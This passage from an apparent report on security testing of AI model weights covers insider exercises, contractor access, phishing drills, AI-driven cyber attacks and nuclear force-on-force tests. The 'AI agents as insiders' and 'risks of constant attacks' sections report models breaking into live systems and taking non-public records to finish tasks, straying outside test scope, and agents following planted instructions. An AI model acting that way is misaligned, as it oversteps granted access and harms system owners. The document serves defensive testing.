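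### How tests go wrong

A developer can get a good result by leaving its weakest systems out of scope. Comparing the scope with the full register of copies of the model's weights would reveal this. Banks have to give reasons for every critical function they exclude, and the authority's attestation lists the functions that the test covered. An AI developer could do the same for copies of its weights. If it excludes the research cluster only because testing it would be inconvenient, the result shows little about whether the weights are safe.

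It is harder to detect that defenders were warned, because a quick response may just mean that they are good at their jobs. Signs of a warning include extra staff on duty in the week the attack began, a burst of overdue repairs shortly before it, or a much faster response than to similar alerts earlier in the year. The control team can help by keeping a dated list of everyone who knew about the test.

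If the testers had too little time, the report will usually show it. They will have neither reached nor properly attacked several flags, or they will have received leg-ups so late that they had only days left for the systems that mattered. Readers would miss this if the summary contained only "the testers did not obtain the weights." The full report should separate routes the testers tried and could not get through from routes they never tried.

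Weaknesses that nobody fixes tend to reappear in the next report, which at a bank may be three years later. Earlier signs that repairs are being neglected are missed deadlines, repairs with no named owner, and weaknesses that managers have marked as "accepted" without explaining the risk. A developer may have good reasons to accept a minor weakness, but if it accepts one that let the dummy file out, it should narrow its protection claim.

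## Simulated insider exercises

An employee who decides to steal model weights already has a valid account and an ordinary reason to work near them. Employees also know the company's routines, including which colleagues approve requests without reading them. Alarms designed to catch outsiders, such as those triggered by a login from an unfamiliar country, may never go off. A developer that claims to be protected against a single employee or contractor with a researcher's access therefore needs tests that start from that access.

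Employees who never planned to steal may still help a criminal because they are bribed, threatened or tricked. RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to well-meaning people who make mistakes. An outsider with a stolen password can also pass as an employee. On a computer system, a bribed researcher's activity looks much like that of an outsider using the researcher's password, so one exercise can cover both. Colleagues could tell them apart more easily by asking what is going on, because only the real researcher can answer convincingly.

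In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files on AI while secretly working for companies based in China. In October 2026 federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), he also used an AI tool meant for employees to find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Anthropic has warned investors that people seek jobs there under false identities and that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

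| Exercise | What counts as success for the testers | Controls it checks | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employee account | Opening or removing a dummy weights file | Access lists, output limits, monitoring | Whether a real employee would try |
| Staged approach to staff | Nobody reports the contact | Training, reporting channels | Recruitment over years; real threats |
| Two-person approval | A forbidden change goes into use | Approval rules, review delays, monitoring | Whether two employees would conspire |
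| Contractor or supplier account | Reaching anything the contract does not cover | Access lists, supplier vetting, account closure | The supplier's other systems |

### A new colleague with an ordinary account

In the simplest exercise, a tester poses as a newly hired researcher and tries to gain access to the model weights. The control team, the few people who know about the test, obtains the tester's account through the normal hiring process, because an account set up by hand may lack permissions that new employees receive automatically. A second account should copy the permissions of someone who has worked there for five years and changed teams twice, since people often keep old access when they move.

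The tester starts with what any employee is allowed to do, such as reading internal documents, searching the code and asking the company's AI tools where the model weights are. Five people cited by AsiaOne said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one repository. The repository's density may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it. OpenAI replied that the repository does not contain model weights and that much of the company's most sensitive work is kept elsewhere under strict access controls. A tester needs the same AI tools as the staff to find out how much such a search reveals.

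Next, the tester requests more access through the usual forms, gives a plausible reason, and records who approved the request and how quickly. The test can also cover physical access. According to the Financial Times report that Constantin summarises, Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. A tester with an ordinary badge could check whether such a rule is enforced at busy times.

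Finally, the tester tries to open a dummy weights file and send it out. RAND's SL3 benchmark limits each kind of flexible access to a list of people. For example, at most 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network. The tester isn't on any of these lists. If the tester can open the file, either a list is wrong or the software doesn't enforce it.

The developer records how much dummy data got out and how many days passed before anybody questioned the tester. Moving 62.5 GB would refute the example claim. A tester who could open the file but took nothing has still found a serious fault, because the tester's role did not include access to it.

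A simulated insider exercise can overstate or understate the risk from a real insider. Testers face no punishment, so they will try things that an employee who fears prison would not. But after a few weeks, a tester knows far less about the system than someone who helped build it, and has no friends at the company to ask for a favour.

### A stranger with an offer

At SL3, RAND calls for clear guidelines for employees on reporting suspicious activity. It also prefers that the security team stage suspicious approaches to employees to check whether they report them.

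The control team picks a random sample of employees from relevant roles and agrees a script with the company's lawyers. A tester then contacts them, posing as, for example, a market researcher who pays for expert opinions. The tester first makes a harmless request, such as a short call about working in AI, and then asks how the company stores its models. The tester stops before anyone reveals a real secret or receives any money, and the control team tells each person within days that it was a test.

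The simulated approach to an employee has to build up slowly because real ones do. RAND points out that a spy need not admit to being one, and can tell an employee that the payment is for trying out a new product. Another method is to ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and then threaten to report the employee for it. According to AsiaOne, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with the accused OpenAI engineer and tried to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. Most job offers in the industry are innocent, so the exercise also tests whether staff know when a contact becomes worth reporting.

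The main measures are the share of employees who report the simulated approach and the time until the first report. Suppose 6 out of 20 report it. The best estimate of the reporting rate is 30 percent, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be from 15 to 52 percent. If it is 30 percent and people decide independently, a spy who approaches five employees has an 83 percent chance of being reported at least once, while a spy who approaches only one has a 30 percent chance. The developer should also check what the security team did with the reports it received.

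RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports having an easy way to report concerns, although colleagues would have had nothing to report in the other 60 percent or so. The figure also covers only thieves who were caught, and it does not show how many honest employees behaved in the same way.

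A staged recruitment attempt can't imitate long-term recruitment by a state. Ana Montes, one of RAND's examples, spied for Cuba inside the US intelligence community for well over a decade. States can also train people before they apply for a job, or threaten an employee's family. An exercise that lasts a few weeks and avoids real threats gives almost no evidence about how staff would respond to these methods.

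Protection against such recruitment has to come mainly from vetting and from limiting what one person can hand over. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for staff with access to the weights to be screened extensively every six months. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues sets an interval of 13 months for its most sensitive roles, and leaves open whether private companies can vet people well enough without government help. A developer can test a small part of its vetting by having a tester apply for a job under an invented identity, but this would not show whether recruiters would catch a spy who applies under a real name.

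### One dishonest approver, or two

A rule that two people must approve any change to the code around the weights can fail if the software doesn't enforce it, the second person approves the change without reading it, or the two collude.

To test whether the software enforces the two-person approval rule, a tester with one engineer's account tries to deploy a harmless change alone. The tester might approve the request from a forgotten second account, add a line after a colleague has approved the rest, or edit the list of approvers. The rule has failed if the change runs without two people approving the final version.

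Testing a reviewer's attention requires a real reviewer who doesn't know about the exercise. The tester hides an obvious fault, such as a line that doubles the output limit, in a long, dull set of edits. Repeating this with ten reviewers shows roughly how often reviewers notice it. The control team must be ready to block the change before it takes effect.

To simulate collusion, one tester proposes a forbidden change and another approves it. The two-person rule will allow the change because it requires only two people, so the exercise measures whether anything else stops them. At SL4, RAND suggests at least 24 hours between a proposal and its approval so that other people can see the change and block it. RAND included the delay to stop an attacker who controls several employees' devices from pushing a change through overnight, but it also gives honest colleagues time to catch two dishonest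 ones. The testers succeed if nobody objects before the delay ends.

How the developer chooses the second person also matters. The NIST guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce recommends rotating the duty to make collusion harder. Suppose 20 people share the duty, including the proposer and one accomplice. If the proposer can pick the approver, the accomplice can approve every request. If software picks at random from the other 19, the accomplice gets a request only once in 19 times on average, and an honest colleague sees it otherwise. But if the proposer can withdraw and resubmit a request, the pair will need 19 attempts on average to succeed. Testers should try this and see whether anyone asks about the withdrawn requests.

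The example claim assumes that no two insiders work together, so a pair's success doesn't refute it but does show how much it depends on that assumption. The assumption is harder to justify for a developer that aims for SL4, since RAND calls for guards and digital systems to prevent even a pair of people from physically reaching the protected servers without further approval.

### A contractor's login and the Mythos Preview incident

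On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected companies because of the model's hacking abilities. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they got in with the credentials of a forum member who worked for an Anthropic contractor.

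*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that, besides using the login, the group guessed where the model was located. They based the guess on knowledge of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. According to The Next Web, it said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that supplier.

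The group used the model but, as far as the reports show, did not obtain its weights. Still, a valid account and a predictable location were enough to reach a model the company considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic's statement referred to a report, which suggests but doesn't prove that its own monitoring had not caught the group first. David Lindner, a security executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access.

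A developer can turn the incident into an exercise. With the supplier's agreement, the control team takes a real contractor's account and lists everything the contract requires it to reach. A tester does some normal work, then looks for models not on the list by trying names and addresses that resemble earlier ones. A second tester then logs in with the same credentials from another city, as a friend of the contractor might. Both testers try again after the contract's official end date. The developer counts the systems they reached that were not on the list and the hours until somebody suspended the account.

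This exercise checks whether the developer limits suppliers' access to what they need. It can't show how well a supplier guards its own systems unless the supplier joins the test. The group got the information from Mercor through an earlier leak at a different company. The breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which RAND uses as an example, also began with a subcontractor's stolen credential, and it exposed tens of millions of background-check records. At SL3, RAND goes further and gives no third-party service any access to the weights. An exercise can confirm that no third-party account has that access.

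### Phishing drills and integrity tests

RAND asks for phishing drills at SL2. The share of staff who fall for the fake message is easy to report, but it depends heavily on how convincing the message is, so a developer can improve its figure by sending a less convincing one. Even a low share may leave the developer exposed. If 2 percent of 3,000 employees type their passwords into a false page, the attacker has 60 passwords. It is more useful to know whether those passwords work without the hardware security keys that SL2 requires, and how soon the first employee raised the alarm.

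An integrity test gives an employee a chance to break a rule. For example, a colleague might share a link to a restricted folder as if by accident, and the security team would see who opens it and who reports it. The EU's code of practice lists such tests, and RAND adds occasional ones at SL4. But RAND cautions that it is unclear how reliably different kinds of test predict behaviour, although at least some have been shown to deter misconduct.

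Even a fairly accurate test would be a poor way to find thieves, because there are so few of them. Suppose 3 of those 3,000 employees are thieves, and a test flags 2 of them along with 5 percent of the honest staff, or about 150 innocent people. These rates are invented, but any realistic figures would give a similar result.

The stronger case for integrity tests is that they deter misconduct, provided staff know the tests happen. An employee tempted to open an unsecured folder may then suspect a trap. A trained spy will expect the trap too and leave the folder alone, so passing the test is weak evidence that an employee isn't working for a state.

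### Consent, law and trust

Staff can't consent to a surprise exercise on the day, but a developer can tell them in contracts and training, without giving dates, that it sometimes stages approaches and tests access. This may make staff more alert, but if the notice is permanent, the results still fairly measure their normal alertness.

The law limits what a developer can do even with consent. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, which would cover many staged phone calls. US federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors on staff. In Germany, an employer usually needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees. The NIST guidance in the draft SL5 standard calls for a legal team to take part in any insider-threat programme and warns that using personnel records could raise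 significant privacy concerns. A developer with offices in several countries may need a different exercise script for each country.

Deception can also do harm that no law prevents. An employee who helped a supposed new colleague out of kindness may feel humiliated to learn that it was a test, and may be less willing to help a real one later. Rules of engagement already forbid threats and bribes. The control team should also avoid stories about illness, debt or family, and let people opt out if they are going through a hard time.

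The most difficult case is an exercise that could discourage whistleblowing. RAND expects a capable spy to choose a story that fits the employee's beliefs. For example, the spy might pose as a campaigner for slowing AI down when approaching someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. A realistic exercise would use the same story. But staff who have met a fake journalist or safety group will hesitate to speak to a real one, and the law may protect some of what they have to disclose, as in California. Confidentiality is already a source of tension. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information.

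Testers should never pose as journalists, regulators, lawyers, union organisers or groups that support whistleblowers. Employees use these channels to report the company's own misconduct, and the developer can't easily restore trust in them. This rule leaves untested one of the most plausible ways an attacker might approach an employee, but that gap is worth accepting because the developer can discuss the approach openly in training.

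Reporting results in aggregate protects individuals. Managers might learn that 14 of 40 researchers reported an approach, but not which 14, and they should receive no figures for groups of fewer than about ten. The testers keep the names only until they have spoken to each person, then delete them. The developer should also promise in advance that nobody will lose pay or a job over a test result, and define a narrow exception for real theft the testers discover.

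This rule is hardest to keep when one of the 20 people who can copy the weights fails a test, because the security team will want the name. The team can usually address the risk without it, by retraining everyone in that role or by limiting what any one of them can do. Such limits also protect against the next person to hold the role.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, recommends surveying staff about how stricter security would affect their work and treating them as partners in improving security. Developers could apply this to insider exercises by asking employees to help design the scripts. Employees know which requests would look normal in their team, and they are more likely to accept a test that colleagues helped write.

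### AI agents as insiders

Developers now give AI agents accounts, tools and access to internal code, so an agent can misuse valid access much as an employee can. *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) makes this comparison, and Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat", although their draft does not yet include measures specific to such models. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI models asked to look up public data broke into live systems and took non-public records. Access tests therefore need to cover agents' accounts as well as people's. A tester can take over an agent's credentials and see what they give access to, or plant a false instruction in a document and see whether the agent follows it. If one agent proposes a change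 and a copy of the same model approves it, a single flaw or planted instruction could mislead both, so the developer should count them as one approver.

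## Choosing between continuous and periodic testing

The draft SL5 standard lets each developer decide how often to hold exfiltration tests, and developers face the same choice with every other adversarial test. A periodic test is a deep exercise that skilled people carry out every one to three years. Large EU banks, for example, must hold one at least every three years. Continuous testing means running automated attacks, or small attacks by the developer's own staff, every day or week. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes both. How much to spend on each depends on which weaknesses it can find and how long a weakness stays open before anyone finds it.

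### Weaknesses that programs find and weaknesses that people find

If an engineer opens a network connection on Tuesday and forgets to close it, a nightly automated test will find it by Wednesday morning, whereas a red team that visited the month before may not return for years.

Continuous tests are also good at finding published software flaws that the developer hasn't patched. Published flaws are becoming more common. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. Each patch also shows attackers what was wrong with the older version. A yearly exercise can check only for flaws known at the time.

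Deep exercises find human failures and new combinations of weaknesses. The lawyer with forgotten access to every encryption key is an example of both. A program that tries known techniques won't identify a lawyer as a useful target or telephone one. People can also test whether the defenders notice an attack and respond. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes exercises by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, at two operators of critical infrastructure. The testers gained control of both operators' Windows domains, the central systems that manage accounts and permissions. One operator's security staff detected and contained the first break-in, while the other's detected nothing.

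### How long a weakness stays open

Suppose tests take place at intervals of T, and each has a probability p of finding a given weakness. A weakness that appears at a random moment waits T/2 on average for the next test. Every time a test misses it, the weakness stays open for another T. The average number of misses before the first success is 1/p − 1. The mean exposure, which is the average time between a weakness appearing and somebody finding it, is therefore:

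T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

If a developer holds an exercise every 36 months and each finds half of the weaknesses, the mean exposure is 36 × (2 − 0.5), or 54 months. This exceeds the interval between exercises because half of the weaknesses survive the first exercise, a quarter survive the second, and so on. A weekly automated attack that finds a given weakness 30 percent of the time has a mean exposure of 2.8 weeks. A mediocre test can therefore produce a shorter mean exposure than a much better one if it runs often enough.

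The difference matters for a slow theft. At 5 GB a week, a thief needs twelve and a half weeks to take the 62.5 GB in the example protection claim. If the theft starts when the weakness appears, and the developer fixes the weakness as soon as a test finds it, the thief has about a 96 percent chance of finishing before the three-yearly exercise finds it. With the weekly test, the chance is about 1 percent. In practice, repairs also take time, which adds to the exposure on either schedule. If they take six months, testing daily instead of weekly will make little difference.

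The formula assumes that each test has an independent chance of finding the weakness. This is roughly true of exercises by different teams with different ideas. It is often false for a program that repeats the same attacks, because a program that misses a weakness one week will probably miss it the next week for the same reason. If the program can't find a weakness at all, p is zero and the mean exposure is infinite, however often the program runs, and further clean reports add no information about that weakness.

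### What FedRAMP's move to continuous checks has shown

FedRAMP, the US programme for cloud services, has tried continuous checks on real companies. Its older rules required "continuous monitoring", but Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) reports that FedRAMP criticised this as effectively just periodic vulnerability scanning. Under FedRAMP's new approach, 20x, cloud providers write programs that repeatedly check whether their security measures work as claimed.

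The pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* require automated checks at least every seven or three days, and checks of human procedures at least every three months. A check that runs every three days and never misses a wrong setting leaves one undetected for a day and a half on average, compared with six months for an equally reliable yearly audit. Providers must treat a failure of the checking process as a vulnerability. Assessors may accept screenshots as evidence only to judge the process that produces them.

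The first pilot, in 2025, covered low-impact services. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and reviewed 13 of them during the pilot. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded that the method could show a service's security in near real time and replace yearly manual assessments. The quality of the submissions ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". A second pilot at the moderate level drew 14 submissions, and FedRAMP found that assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing had to be. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first to earn certification under the full process at the class closest to the old moderate level, in November 2026.

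The FedRAMP pilots show that frequent automated checks are practical for ordinary cloud services, but not yet that they are enough to protect model weights. For SL4, RAND asks for controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, which is one level above anything in the pilots. FedRAMP's original claim that automation could do most of a security assessment also covered only "simple cloud-native services", which excludes a research cluster with custom hardware and constantly changing code. FedRAMP's accounts of the pilots give no evidence that attackers succeeded less often, because they count submissions and authorisations rather than break-ins.

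FedRAMP warns assessors that a green status on a dashboard can hide missing accounts or an incomplete inventory. At an AI developer, the inventory could omit a forgotten snapshot of the weights. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), which becomes mandatory on 7 December 2026, still lists penetration testing, along with automated control testing, among the ways to find vulnerabilities.

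### What AI attackers change

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results that cast doubt on the usual practice of having programs test for known weaknesses and people look for new combinations of them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an attack by OpenAI's models on the institute's hardest simulated network.

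Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed its design, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. The models received no help beyond their goal, which was to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research part of the network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, RAND's $10,000 budget for an OC2 attacker would pay for about 60 runs.

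The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, although AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. A developer that attacked such a network every week with the older model could have seen every attack fail for a long time, and then had a newer model compromise the network in a day.

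*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several test conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's machines had automated protection, but nobody, human or AI, was there to respond to an attack. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in password protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

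For an AI developer with good defences, the setup error makes Zero Energy most comparable to a test that starts inside the network, so the result shows little about how hard it is to get in from the internet. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately. The result also doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection, because nobody was watching. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues, for a similar reason, that evaluations of AI attackers should include active defenders.

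Even with an administrator's password, a thief would still have to find the weights, decrypt them and get 62.5 GB past the output limits. A hardware limit at the edge of the network does not depend on who controls the Windows accounts inside. The test also involved no employees, so it could not check whether an attacker could trick them, which is one of the main things people look for in a deep exercise.

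Two findings do carry over. Expert review and standard controls did not remove every route, and a machine could find one cheaply without a hint. A developer should assume that an attacker who gets a foothold can search for unusual combinations much faster than a small human team could. The safeguards on public models slow such attackers down, but probably not for long. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without those safeguards, trailed the frontier by six to ten months in AISI's 2025 evaluations. AISI has since measured smaller gaps, though it cautions that these don't predict how soon open models will match the latest jumps in capability.

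Defenders can use the same models. The most detailed public example comes from AISI, which had several AI models attack a copy of its own research platform for two weeks. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* explains how one model found a five-step chain that reached the data, at a cost of under £150. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed it. The live platform had the same weakness, which AISI fixed.

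AI developers have published much less about attacking their own infrastructure with AI. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it had "scaled up robustness testing of our safeguards and security controls". This could equally mean AI agents attacking its network, tests by humans, or attempts to make the model help with a crime. A developer that wants credit for attacking its own infrastructure with AI would have to state which model attacked which systems, what access it started with, and what happened.

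AI attackers have limits too. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated "Hard" but none of those rated "Elite". In the formula, p was well above zero for many difficult weaknesses but apparently at or near zero for the hardest ones, which an OC5 attacker would be most likely to use.

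### Risks of constant attacks

A program that attacks continuously also sets off alerts continuously. If it causes 50 alerts a day and a real intruder causes one a year, only one alert in about 18,000 is real, and staff will soon stop looking closely. Software can compare each alert with a log of what the test did and pass on any alert that doesn't match. This is safer than ignoring every alert from the testing server, which would hide an intruder who took over that server. The testing program should not be able to edit the log after the fact, because an intruder who controlled it could then add false entries that match the alerts from a theft.

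False findings take up time as well. When AISI's models read the platform's source code, they produced more reports of serious flaws than any other method, but many of the flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Only the most experienced engineers could tell which mattered, so this method took the most human time, although it was the easiest to start. A developer can reduce this burden by having the program report a weakness only after exploiting it on a test copy. The developer would then miss some real weaknesses that the program could describe but not exploit.

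AISI avoided outages by attacking a separate copy of its platform that contained no real data. An AI developer can test disruptive attacks the same way, but it should also try harmless attacks on the live system, such as trying to open a dummy file from an account that shouldn't have access.

Attackers have reason to steal the testing system itself, because over time it collects passwords, working attack tools and a list of unfixed weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers are already using AI frameworks that others built for red-teaming. Tools and accounts left behind after a test are also dangerous, since RAND saw one AI model save time and money by building on a previous model's break-in. The developer should therefore delete planted tools and accounts after every run, give the testing system passwords that expire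 within hours, and guard its records as strictly as the design of the defences. If the developer rents the attacking model from another company, it should also consider that the conversation logs may reveal its weaknesses.

Automated attackers can also stray outside the systems they have permission to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own cyber tests. Written instructions to stay within the scope are therefore not enough. Network rules and account permissions that the model can't change have to set the limits, and someone on duty must be able to cut the model off.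 An exfiltration test needs one outbound connection, which should lead only to the developer's own receiving server.

### Schedules that use both

We can compare schedules by putting invented but plausible numbers into the exposure formula. Suppose a weekly automated attack can detect four-fifths of new weaknesses and has a 30 percent chance of finding each of these in a given week. Only people can find the remaining fifth, and each deep exercise has a 50 percent chance of finding each of those. The last row assumes that half of the weaknesses only people can find arrive with a large change, such as a new data centre. A team tests each such change before real weights depend on it, and also finds half of the weaknesses present.

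| Schedule | Exposure if automation can find it | Exposure if only people can | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise every three years | 54 months | 54 months | 54 months |
| Exercise every year | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| Weekly automated attacks | 20 days | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Weekly attacks, exercise every three years | 20 days | 54 months | 11 months |
| Weekly attacks, exercise every year | 20 days | 18 months | 4 months |
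| Weekly attacks, yearly exercise, tests after large changes | 20 days | 13.5 months | 3 months |

Adding weekly automated attacks to a three-yearly exercise cuts average exposure from 54 months to 11. Almost all the remaining exposure comes from weaknesses that automation can't find. Running the automated attacks daily instead of weekly would reduce the average by only about two weeks, while holding the exercise every year would reduce it by seven months. Once a developer has decent automation, it should spend any additional testing money on people.

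The procedure for banks takes about 14 months, so a developer that followed it every year would have to start each exercise before the last had finished. A developer could instead run the full procedure every two or three years and a smaller exercise in the years between, using the same scope document and a team that concentrates on one or two routes. A smaller exercise would find fewer weaknesses, so the 18 months in the table is optimistic. But the example protection claim lasts one calendar year, and if the developer ran only one exercise every three years, two out of three claims would have no new test by human attackers to support them.

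AI agents might eventually reduce the values in the third column at lower cost. If attempts were independent, a monthly attack with a 1-in-18 chance of finding such a weakness would, over a year, be about as likely to find it as a yearly human exercise with a 50% chance. Attempts that use the same model with the same instructions aren't independent, so the developer should vary the starting account, the instructions and, above all, the model.

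Some events should trigger a test whatever the calendar says.

| Event | What may have changed | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre or cloud provider | There are new copies of the weights, and new people near them | Physical entry and an exfiltration test, before real weights arrive |
| The developer trains a much more capable model | Stronger attackers want the weights, and agents inside the company can do more | The attacker named in the claim, and access from agents' accounts |
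| Somebody releases a stronger AI attacker | Routes that were too difficult may have become cheap | Earlier failed attacks, repeated with the new model |
| A theft or break-in, at the developer or a similar company | Attackers know a route that works | The same route and variations on it |

The third trigger will come up often. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Length here means the time human experts would need for the task. At that pace, it would grow about 200-fold in the three years between bank-style exercises. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, but even one year at that pace would bring a six-fold increase. An attack that failed in 2025 is therefore weak evidence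 about what attackers could do in 2027, even if the developer has changed nothing. Repeating the attack with a new model may cost only a few hundred dollars, so a developer can afford to do this for every major release.

A retest can be limited to significant changes since the previous assessment, as in an earlier FedRAMP proposal. This saves money, but a new data centre can also weaken the security of existing ones, for example if its technicians receive accounts that work at every site. Testers should therefore be free to move from the changed part into the rest of the system. The developer should also define in writing, in advance, what counts as a significant change, because a team in a hurry to start training in a new data centre has an incentive to decide that it is much like the last one.

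## What sectors that already use both have found

AI developers have published little about how their controls perform under attack, but other sectors have longer records. US nuclear plants, UK banks, and US government and infrastructure networks already have controls, and officials arrange realistic attacks to test whether those controls work.

| Who is tested | Baseline | Test | Judge | Result | What is public |
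|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | A security plan that the regulator approves, plus inspections | Mock armed attack at least every three years | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 of 33 exercises failed in 2025 | Yearly totals; details stay secret |
| UK banks and other financial firms | Supervisors' expectations on operational resilience | Red-team exercise on live systems | Financial regulators | 469 successful tactics in 13 assessments in 2025 | Common weaknesses; no firm named |
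| A US federal agency | Federal security rules | Unannounced red-team exercise, five months | CISA | Testers controlled the Windows network, unseen | Step-by-step account; agency unnamed |
| A US infrastructure operator | Its own controls; CISA recommends a minimum set | Red-team exercise, about three months | CISA | Testers controlled the Windows network but not the industrial equipment | Step-by-step account; operator unnamed |

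### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires every nuclear plant to be able to defeat a "design-basis threat", a written description of the attackers' numbers, equipment and tactics. As RAND does with its levels, the NRC defines the attacker first and bases the security measures on that definition. The plant's owner writes a security plan for the NRC to approve, and until 2026 inspectors checked it under 11 procedures, on subjects such as access control, guard training and cybersecurity. A 2005 law also requires a "force-on-force" exercise at least every three years.

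Inspectors first tour the site and use a model of it to talk through possible attacks, with advice from active-duty special forces. A few weeks later, mock attackers with laser gear and blank-firing weapons try to reach a "target set", a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. One group of guards plays the defenders while another keeps protecting the plant. The NRC calls the exercise ineffective if the attackers simulate destroying the whole set and marginal if they destroy part of it. It calls the result indeterminate if something artificial, such as a serious mistake by the referees, spoiled the exercise.

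Nuclear plants once did badly in mock attacks. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that by 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. Of those tested, 27 (47 percent) could not stop the attackers from simulating a meltdown, although the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. For 2025, the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 completed exercises, of which 30 were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. In 2023, the NRC recorded one ineffective exercise out of 35.

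Lyman estimates that 5 to 10 percent of plants still fail each year. The NRC counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025. If every year had about 18 inspections, as 2023 and 2025 did, at most 6 percent of inspections included a failure, which is near the bottom of his range. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the NRC toughened the design-basis threat after the September 2001 attacks, and Lyman says that security has improved significantly.

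Even so, NRC staff wrote in 2026 that exercises still reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in approved plans. For example, inspectors watching the exercises have told plants to improve how guards move and identify targets, so that they don't shoot each other.

The public gets the totals, and Congress also receives a classified version. The NRC keeps the details of each failure secret so that real attackers can't use them, but outsiders can still follow the industry's failure rate.

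### One company on both sides

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut already guarded 30 of the country's 64 nuclear plants, according to POGO, a watchdog group. Critics feared that its attackers might go easy on its guards.

After the NRC raised the conflict, the institute made three commitments. The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its guard business. The team would include guards from competitors' sites, and nobody would attack their own plant. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) judged these steps reasonable but found that the NRC had no authority to enforce them. The institute could check team lists, but it had to rely on the chief executive's word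 about whom the manager reported to. In March 2006 that manager moved to an operations job elsewhere in Wackenhut.

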